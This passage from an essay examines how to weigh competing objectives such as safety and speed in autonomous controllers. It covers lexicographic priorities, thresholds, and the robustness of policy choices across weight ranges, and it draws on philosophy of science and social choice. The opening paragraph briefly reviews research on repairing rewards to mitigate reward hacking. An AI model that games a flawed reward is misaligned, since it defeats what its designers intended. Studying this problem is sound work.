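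Two more recent papers try to repair the reward or guard against its flaws. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a reward using comparisons between runs. It tests the method on Pan and colleagues' tasks with simulated comparisons, because collecting enough from experts would cost too much. The simulated judges presumably have access to the true reward, so these tests don't show whether people would notice a missing objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) guards against the worst reward that is still correlated with the proxy. In its COVID task, the true reward gives the political term a coefficient of 10, the same as infections, but the training reward omits the term. In the paper's analysis of feature weights, two of the methods give the political term a weight of zero, so guarding against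 the worst case doesn't necessarily restore a missing objective.

### Strict priorities and hard limits

Even with the right objectives and accurate measurements, a weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for a loss of another. Changing the weights changes how much is enough, but it can't rule out the trade-off, and some requirements shouldn't be traded off like this. For example, a delivery robot should keep off a customer's lawn, but avoiding the lawn never justifies attempting a kerb it can't climb.

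A strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. A heavy weight can imitate this when the range of possible scores is known. If speed can vary by at most 100 points, a safety weight above 100/101, or 0.990, ensures that one extra point of safety outweighs any loss of speed. If speed could vary by 1,000 points, the weight would have to exceed 0.999, so a weight that preserves the priority on one route may fail on another.

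In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How built a priority method for robots whose trained networks stay frozen. It adjusts each planned path in steps. Let f be the cost of ignoring the user's preference, such as staying off the lawn, and g the cost of an infeasible path, such as one over a high kerb. The method moves the path in the direction that lowers f, adding just enough of the direction that lowers g to make g fall at a target rate. In symbols, it subtracts a small multiple of

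∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max( (φ − ∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0 ),

where ∇ denotes the direction and steepness of a cost's increase, and φ is the required rate. The number λ acts as a weight that the method recalculates at every step, and it is zero when following the preference already lowers g fast enough. The protection is approximate, since it holds exactly only for very small steps.

Jia and How compared sensitivity by having a robot arm move a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. They varied both the constant that sets φ in their method and the fixed weight on g in the weighted sum from 0.001 to 1,000.

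| Parameter value | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, priority method | 75% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, weighted sum | 35% | 45% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The priority method reached 100% success at every setting from 0.1 upwards, whereas the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1. Raising the priority method's constant beyond what is needed changes nothing, but an excessive fixed weight keeps pushing the rod away from the obstacles and therefore from the gaps it has to pass through. The two parameters are different quantities, so results at the same setting are not directly comparable. At their best settings both methods succeeded every time, and Jia and How do not claim a significant advantage in mean success on this task. Needing less tuning is still useful when every test takes up time on a robot.

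In their delivery simulation, priorities also improved the results. The robot reached 56.0 of 60 destinations on average, compared with 49.7 to 51.0 for three tuned weighted sums. It drove 2.6 metres on lawns per trip instead of 6.3 to 6.8, but it drove about 9 metres further. Jia and How attribute the difference between the delivery and robot arm tasks to scale, because a long delivery route can cross far more lawn than a short one, while the arm's obstacles were always the same size. On a third task, moving household objects, the two methods did equally well.

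Prioritizing objectives doesn't add a missing one, however. In three of the method's 12 failures over 180 deliveries, the robot moved into an area where both costs were low and then couldn't climb back onto the pavement. Neither cost reflected whether the robot could still reach its destination from there.

### Thresholds need testing too

A strict priority order is too rigid if lower-priority objectives only break exact ties. With safety first, the delivery vehicle would have to use D, which scores 7 points higher than C on safety but 30 points lower on speed. A practical version keeps every policy within some tolerance of the best safety score and then picks the fastest. A hard limit works the same way but uses a fixed minimum safety score. Both methods remove the weights, but the choice of policy then depends on the tolerance or the minimum.

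| Minimum safety score | Tolerance below the best score of 92 | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 52 or more | A |
| Above 40, up to 70 | 22 to just under 52 | B |
| Above 70, up to 77 | 15 to just under 22 | E |
| Above 77, up to 85 | 7 to just under 15 | C |
| Above 85, up to 92 | Less than 7 | D |

The analyst can test a threshold much like a weight, by setting a plausible range and finding where the choice changes. A minimum of 60 is at least 10 points from the nearest value where the choice changes, so B is a fairly stable choice. At a minimum of 70, a measurement error of one point could exclude B. Above 92, no policy qualifies, so the operator needs a rule for that case.

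Like minimax regret, a tolerance makes the choice depend on which policies are available. With a tolerance of 10, the vehicle uses C. If D became unavailable, the best safety score would fall to 85, E would come within the tolerance, and the vehicle would use E instead. A fixed minimum of 82 would select C in both cases. The order of priorities also affects the choice, since putting speed first with the same tolerance selects B.

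Jia and How's method has several thresholds of this kind. It keeps paths within 0.1 of the lowest feasibility cost, then within 0.05 of the lowest preference cost, and then within 1.5 metres of the best progress in the delivery task. Their reported sweeps vary the constant behind φ and the step size but leave these tolerances fixed, so the results don't show how sensitive the robot is to them. The delivery task also treats steps of 0.10 metres or more as impassable, a limit the researchers took from climbing tests with the simulated robot. An experiment can check that limit, but the customer has to decide how much extra lawn is acceptable for a faster delivery.

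## Can robustness replace settling the weights?

Weights, strict priorities and thresholds all require someone to decide a trade-off, which many operators would rather not do. If the controller is robust to changes in its weights, perhaps nobody has to find out which weighting is right.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The right weights lie in the plausible range.
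2. Every weighting in the range selects a policy that meets the standard of acceptability.
3. The standard is sound, so any policy that meets it really is acceptable.
4. Therefore the policy that the right weights select is acceptable.

The argument is valid, since premises 1 and 2 imply that the policy meets the standard, and premise 3 then implies that it is acceptable. But doubts about the premises add up, so if their chances of being false are 5%, 5% and 10%, the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 80% likely.

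Whether premise 1 is necessary depends on the standard. If the standard is the safety limit of 60 and the operator will freeze policy B, premise 1 is unnecessary, and the conclusion depends only on whether 60 is a sound limit and B's score of 70 is accurate. If the standard is low regret, premise 1 is essential, because B's regret is at most 4.5 points for a safety weight w between 0.4 and 0.7 but 14.8 points at w = 0.9.

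The conclusion is also fairly weak. B and C both meet the safety limit, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either, although C scores 20 points lower than B on speed and 15 points higher on safety.

Premise 1 also leaves open whose weights are right. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, review the field from an ethical perspective and describe a self-driving car whose passenger has back pain, a small budget and no hurry. The passenger's weights are 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. At a speed bump, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0. If the other two weights keep their ratio, braking remains the preferred choice until the weight on speed reaches about 0.24, so the decision is fairly robust to doubts about this passenger's weights. But the decision also affects a pedestrian beyond the bump, and a range of weights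 built from the passenger's answers does not account for the pedestrian.

The right weights can also change. Deschamps and colleagues note that an owner's preferences may change suddenly in an emergency, and that the preferences people reveal can differ from their real ones. A range that included the right weights during testing may therefore exclude them later.

### Agreement without a common measure

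Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to add up the welfare of different people. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that they had mostly treated welfare as either fully comparable between people, as Alfred Marshall did, or not comparable at all, as Lionel Robbins did. Sen pointed out that many ordinary judgements fall between these extremes. For example, someone can conclude that the burning of Rome did more harm to the other Romans than good to Nero without an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs.

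Sen's model uses a weighted sum with a set of possible weightings instead of a single one. It ranks one option above another if the first is better under every weighting in the set. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. When the weights apply to objectives instead of people, the ordering shows how far the weightings in a given range agree. The vehicle's five policies form ten pairs to compare.

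| Plausible range of w | Pairs ranked the same way throughout |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.45 only | 10 of 10 |

In each of the two middle rows, one pair ties at one end of the range. Between 0.4 and 0.7, every weighting ranks D below C, and none ranks A above C. The operator can therefore reject A and D while people still disagree about the weights. Between 0.3 and 0.5, B beats all four rivals, so the operator can choose it without a more precise weighting. This is the best case for using robustness instead of settling the weights, and it is sound because every weighting under consideration leads to the same decision.

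The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a political version of the same idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). The parties to a legal dispute agree on an outcome and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

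The choice of B could be such an agreement. A customer who values a point of safety at half a point of speed prefers B to A because B gains 30 points of safety and loses only 10 points of speed. A resident who values a point of safety at 1.2 points of speed also chooses B, because moving to C would mean giving up slightly more than 1.2 points of speed for each extra point of safety. A third person, who rejects such trade-offs and wants the fastest vehicle with a safety score of at least 60, chooses B too. All three can sign the same decision, though they would explain it quite differently.

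They can agree because B is best over a wide range of exchange rates, from one third of a point of speed to four thirds. If the operator could choose from a hundred closely spaced policies, each might be best over only a narrow range, and people with different weights would rarely choose the same one. They might still find each other's choices nearly as good as their own.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. People who agree in the abstract that "safety comes first" can still disagree about whether to deploy B or C. An agreement to deploy B settles only the current choice. If a software update added a policy with a speed of 70 and a safety score of 82, the customer would keep B and the resident would switch. An operator who relies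 on agreement about B therefore has to check for agreement again whenever the available policies change.

### When agreement shows nothing

Biologists have argued about this kind of reasoning since 1966, when Richard Levins defended studying one question with several simplified models. He argued that if models with different simplifications give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

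*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) illustrates this with predator-prey models. In the simplest one, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and a and b describe how well predators catch prey and turn them into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey on average. More complicated models, which limit the prey's food supply or the predators' appetite, still predict that prey will increase relative to predators. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever in regular cycles, but that prediction no longer holds when crowding among the prey limits their growth.

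Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement of this kind isn't evidence for the result. Weisberg reconstructs their argument as three cases. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, whatever all of them imply is true. If the scientist knows that every model is false, the models' agreement proves nothing, because false models can share a false implication. It also proves nothing if the scientist doesn't know whether any model is true.

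For weights, the condition that one of the models be true includes premise 1 and several further assumptions. Each tested weighting belongs to a model that also includes the list of objectives, the measured scores and the decision to add them up. If any of these is wrong, every model in the test is wrong, however wide the range of weights. Agreement among 300 weightings then doesn't show that the result is right, because all 300 models share the same mistake.

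In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had overlooked the structure of the argument. The models share a core C, which the scientist believes or wants to test, and differ in a variable part V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each variable part implies the result R, and the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If they cover only some alternatives, confidence that C implies R should grow with their variety.

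This reply works unusually well for weights, because an analyst can cover infinitely many weightings by testing the corners of the range, whereas a biologist can rarely list every alternative assumption. But it shows only that, if the objectives, scores and additive form are right, B is best throughout the range. Weisberg makes a similar point about biology, where researchers must know that the shared core describes the system in question before they use such a result to explain or predict something real.

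In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen responds to a 2025 paper by Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone. They argue that accounts of confirmation by robustness treat logical truths as if they were new evidence, even though a perfect reasoner would already know everything a model implies. Their objection applies to re-scoring, because arithmetic on scores the analyst already has supplies no new information about how safely the vehicle drives.

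Lehtinen agrees that showing a result to be robust across models doesn't by itself make it better supported by observation, but argues that real scientists still learn something. When they derive a result without an assumption that had seemed necessary, they become more confident that the remaining assumptions are responsible for it. Lehtinen expects the gain to be modest and says the result may never become highly probable on these grounds alone. Agreement among experiments is different because each experiment adds an observation. Measuring the vehicle's near misses in a second simulator and then on a test track would provide evidence of this kind, but applying fifty more weightings to the same scores would not.

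Climate researchers also run their models with the supposed cause removed. Models without the warming effect of carbon dioxide fail to reproduce the observed rise in temperature, which supports the view that carbon dioxide caused it. Engineers can similarly set the weight on safety to zero. If the controller still chooses B, B's safety score wasn't the reason for the choice, and the agreement across weightings is little evidence of how the controller values safety.

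### Two operators

Suppose one operator chooses a weight range of 0.3 to 0.5 after asking customers, residents and the road authority. The authority also sets a minimum safety score of 60, and tests on a track confirm the simulator's safety scores. Throughout the range, B leads every rival by at least 2 points, which is more than the measurement error. The operator will deploy B without further training. Customers want 0.3 and residents want 0.5, but the operator doesn't need to settle their disagreement because it would deploy B either way.

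A second operator tests a much wider range of weights, from 0.1 to 0.7. In this operator's simulator, pedestrians always jump clear of a fast vehicle, so policy A receives a safety score of 75 instead of 40. A's weighted score becomes 90 − 15w, which is the highest of the five at every weight below 0.75. A therefore wins throughout the tested range, its regret is zero, and its safety score is 15 points above the limit of 60. All three robustness claims appear to hold, even though A is the most dangerous of the five policies.

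The second operator's range was three times as wide as the first's. This didn't help, because premises 2 and 3 both relied on the simulator. An hour watching the vehicle near real pedestrians (with a safety driver) would probably have helped more than any number of extra weightings.

### Who sets the range and the limits

Choosing a plausible range is itself a judgement about weights, which looks like a serious problem for a method meant to avoid such judgements. An operator who excludes every w below 0.25 has decided that a point of safety is worth at least a third of a point of speed. If the operator then varies the ends of the range, they must also choose limits for that variation. The only way to avoid the judgement entirely is to test every possible weighting, and no pair of the vehicle's policies keeps the same order under all of them.

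The best reply is that a range requires a weaker judgement that more people can accept. Someone who values a point of safety at half a point of speed and someone who values it at two points can both agree that it is worth more than a third of a point. The range's exact boundaries usually don't matter either. A range from 0.3 to 0.5 and one from 0.26 to 0.56 both select B, so the operator only needs to defend the claim that a point of safety is worth between one third and four thirds of a point of speed. I think this reply largely succeeds.

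 It does concede that the operator has settled something about the weights, just less than a single number.

Acceptability limits raise the same difficulty. An operator who sets the minimum safety score at 60 and then picks the fastest policy gets B. This operator gives up 10 points of speed relative to A for 30 more points of safety, but declines to give up another 20 points of speed for the 15 points of safety that a minimum of 80 would add. Someone who gave safety a weight between 0.25 and 0.571 would make the same choices, so the limit has the same effect as a weight in that range, without anyone having to state one.

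But a limit can be justified in ways that a weight can't. A road authority may have the legal power to set it, or the operator may have promised it to residents. The operator then doesn't have to show that 60 is the ideal trade-off, only that someone with the authority to choose it did so. The limit still involves a trade-off, and the authority may have made it badly, but the operator hasn't hidden it inside a technical test.

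Ranges can also exclude minorities. Suppose nine residents in ten have weights between 0.3 and 0.5, and the rest, mostly people who cross the road slowly, have a weight of 0.85. An analyst who drops the most extreme tenth of answers will select B, which gives the remaining residents no regret but the excluded residents a regret of 11.2 points. Including the excluded residents changes the minimax regret choice to E, which lowers their regret to about 7 points but raises the regret of residents at 0.3 from zero to 6.3.

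Including everyone has a drawback, because the result of a worst-case rule doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. If one resident with a weight of 0.99 joins the survey, the choice moves again, to C, which is 20 points slower than B. The better reply to the objection is to exclude weightings for stated reasons instead of for being rare. A weight based on a mistaken belief about how the vehicle brakes is a fair candidate for exclusion, but one held by people who face a greater risk than everyone else isn't, even if they are very few.

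A developer who wants to pass the test can do so more easily than this suggests. If B and C are each best in part of the range from 0.3 to 0.7, lowering the upper end to 0.57 makes B best throughout. Redesigning an objective works even better. Suppose the developer replaces the safety score with the percentage of weeks without an insurance claim, on which A scores 97, D scores 99 and the others score 98. A is then best at every weight below 0.91. A range that extends to w = 0.9 favors safety much less than it appears to. At that weight, one percentage point is worth nine points of speed, but going from 97% to 99% cuts the weeks with a claim by two thirds.

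A team that adjusts the range of weights or the objectives after each failed test will eventually pass, even if it acts in good faith and each adjustment seems sensible.

Publishing the map of switching points deals with the narrowed range. Readers can check a result such as "B is best whenever a point of safety is worth between one third and four thirds of a point of speed" against their own values, and the result doesn't depend on a range the developer chose. Redesigned objectives are harder to deal with, because the map would still look perfectly stable. Addressing them requires raw measurements that others can score differently and, ideally, someone outside the developer's team to choose what the vehicle is scored on.

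### If no weighting is right

So far we have assumed that the right weights exist, even if they are hard to find. Some philosophers would reject that assumption. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, in which case they are "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par as artists, and so might careers in accounting and skydiving.

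Suppose a person comparing accounting with another career finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in accounting would make it the better career. But often the person still finds neither better even with the higher salary, so the two weren't equal.

Chang then has to show that such things are comparable at all. Mozart is clearly better than a talentless sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang then imagines the sculptor improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one could "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains from a heap one at a time. *Parity and Comparability* also raises a concern about this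 part of Chang's argument.

Using a range of weights produces the same small-improvement pattern without assuming that either side of that dispute is right. Between w = 0.4 and w = 0.7, neither B nor C is better at every weighting. Raising B's speed by one point makes it better than the original B at every weighting, but not better than C across the range, because C still leads by 4.2 points at w = 0.7.

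B and its improved version have to be compared at each weighting, though. Over the same range, B's weighted score runs from 73 to 76 and the improved version's from 73.3 to 76.6. These intervals overlap, so they don't show that the improved version scores higher at every weighting. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, has a deeper objection to interval representations and argues that they are incompatible with parity.

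If no weighting is uniquely right, premise 1 has to be that every admissible weighting lies in the range, and the conclusion becomes that the controller is acceptable under all of them. This premise is harder to satisfy. If there were one right weighting, a range that omits a small group's weights might still include it. But if the group's weights are as admissible as anyone else's, omitting them makes the revised premise false.

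Robustness then seems to be all that weighted scores can provide. Sen's incomplete ordering rejects A and D for weights between 0.4 and 0.7, and no further fact about the weights would decide between B and C. The choice might still be justified in another way. Residents could vote, or the operator could choose B, explain why and accept responsibility. If B and C are on a par, choosing either isn't a mistake, but the people affected can still reasonably ask who chose and whether they had a say.

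Incomplete orderings also cause a problem with software updates. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that "not worse than" is a weaker relation than "at least as good as" when some things are on a par. Suppose the operator approves any update that isn't worse than the current version. C can then replace the improved B, because C is no worse under some weightings, and the original B can replace C for the same reason. After these two updates, the vehicle is a point slower than it was with the improved B, and no safer. Comparing each update with all earlier versions, instead of only the latest, would catch this.

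Disagreement about weights is poor evidence that no right weights exist. People may disagree because they haven't thought enough about the trade-off or lack facts about the risks, in which case more information would help. If the words "more important" are vague, further surveys won't make them precise, though an authority could define them more exactly. Operators should be slow to declare two policies on a par when one is cheaper to deploy.

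### When no policy passes everywhere

Sometimes no policy meets the standard throughout the range, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the operator requires a speed of at least 65 and a safety score of at least 80, none of the five policies qualifies, and changing the weights can't fix that. The operator has to build a better vehicle, openly relax one of the requirements, or not deploy.

In other cases each weighting has an acceptable policy, but no single policy is acceptable at all of them. Suppose the operator will tolerate a regret of up to 5 points for w between 0.3 and 0.9. C comes closest, but its largest regret is 9.5. The range may combine two situations, with weights of 0.3 to 0.6 on industrial estates and 0.6 to 0.9 near schools. B's regret on the estates is then at most 1 point, and C's near the schools is at most 3.3. The operator can use B on the estates and C near the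 schools, after testing what happens when the vehicle switches between them.

This won't work if the range reflects different people's views about the same street. The operator can then ask the question on which the regret depends, or let a legitimate body decide, but some people will get a policy that scores well below the best one under their own weights. An honest report would identify them and include how much they lose.

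The list of policies should also include not deploying the vehicle. If a parked vehicle has a speed of 0 and a safety score of 100, it scores highest at every weight above 0.8. Someone with a weight of 0.85 therefore wants no delivery vehicle, but comparing only the five driving policies would count that person as supporting D.

### Evidence, deliberation and justification

A robust result shows that the choice of B doesn't depend on where in the range the weights lie. Any remaining doubt is therefore about the objectives, the measurements or the range itself.

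Robustness is probably more useful for showing what people need to discuss. If a committee is divided between weights of 0.3 and 0.5, it can stop arguing, because both lead to B. If it is divided between 0.5 and 0.7, it still has to choose between B and C, but it doesn't need to settle the exact weights and can use the time saved to discuss whether the safety score measures the right thing.

Justifying the trade-off to someone harmed by it is harder. Suppose a vehicle following B injures a pedestrian, who asks why the operator didn't use C, which was safer. If the range stopped at 0.5, the operator can truthfully answer that every weighting in it favoured B. But the pedestrian can ask why the range stopped there, and the operator then has to explain why C's extra safety wasn't worth the loss of speed.
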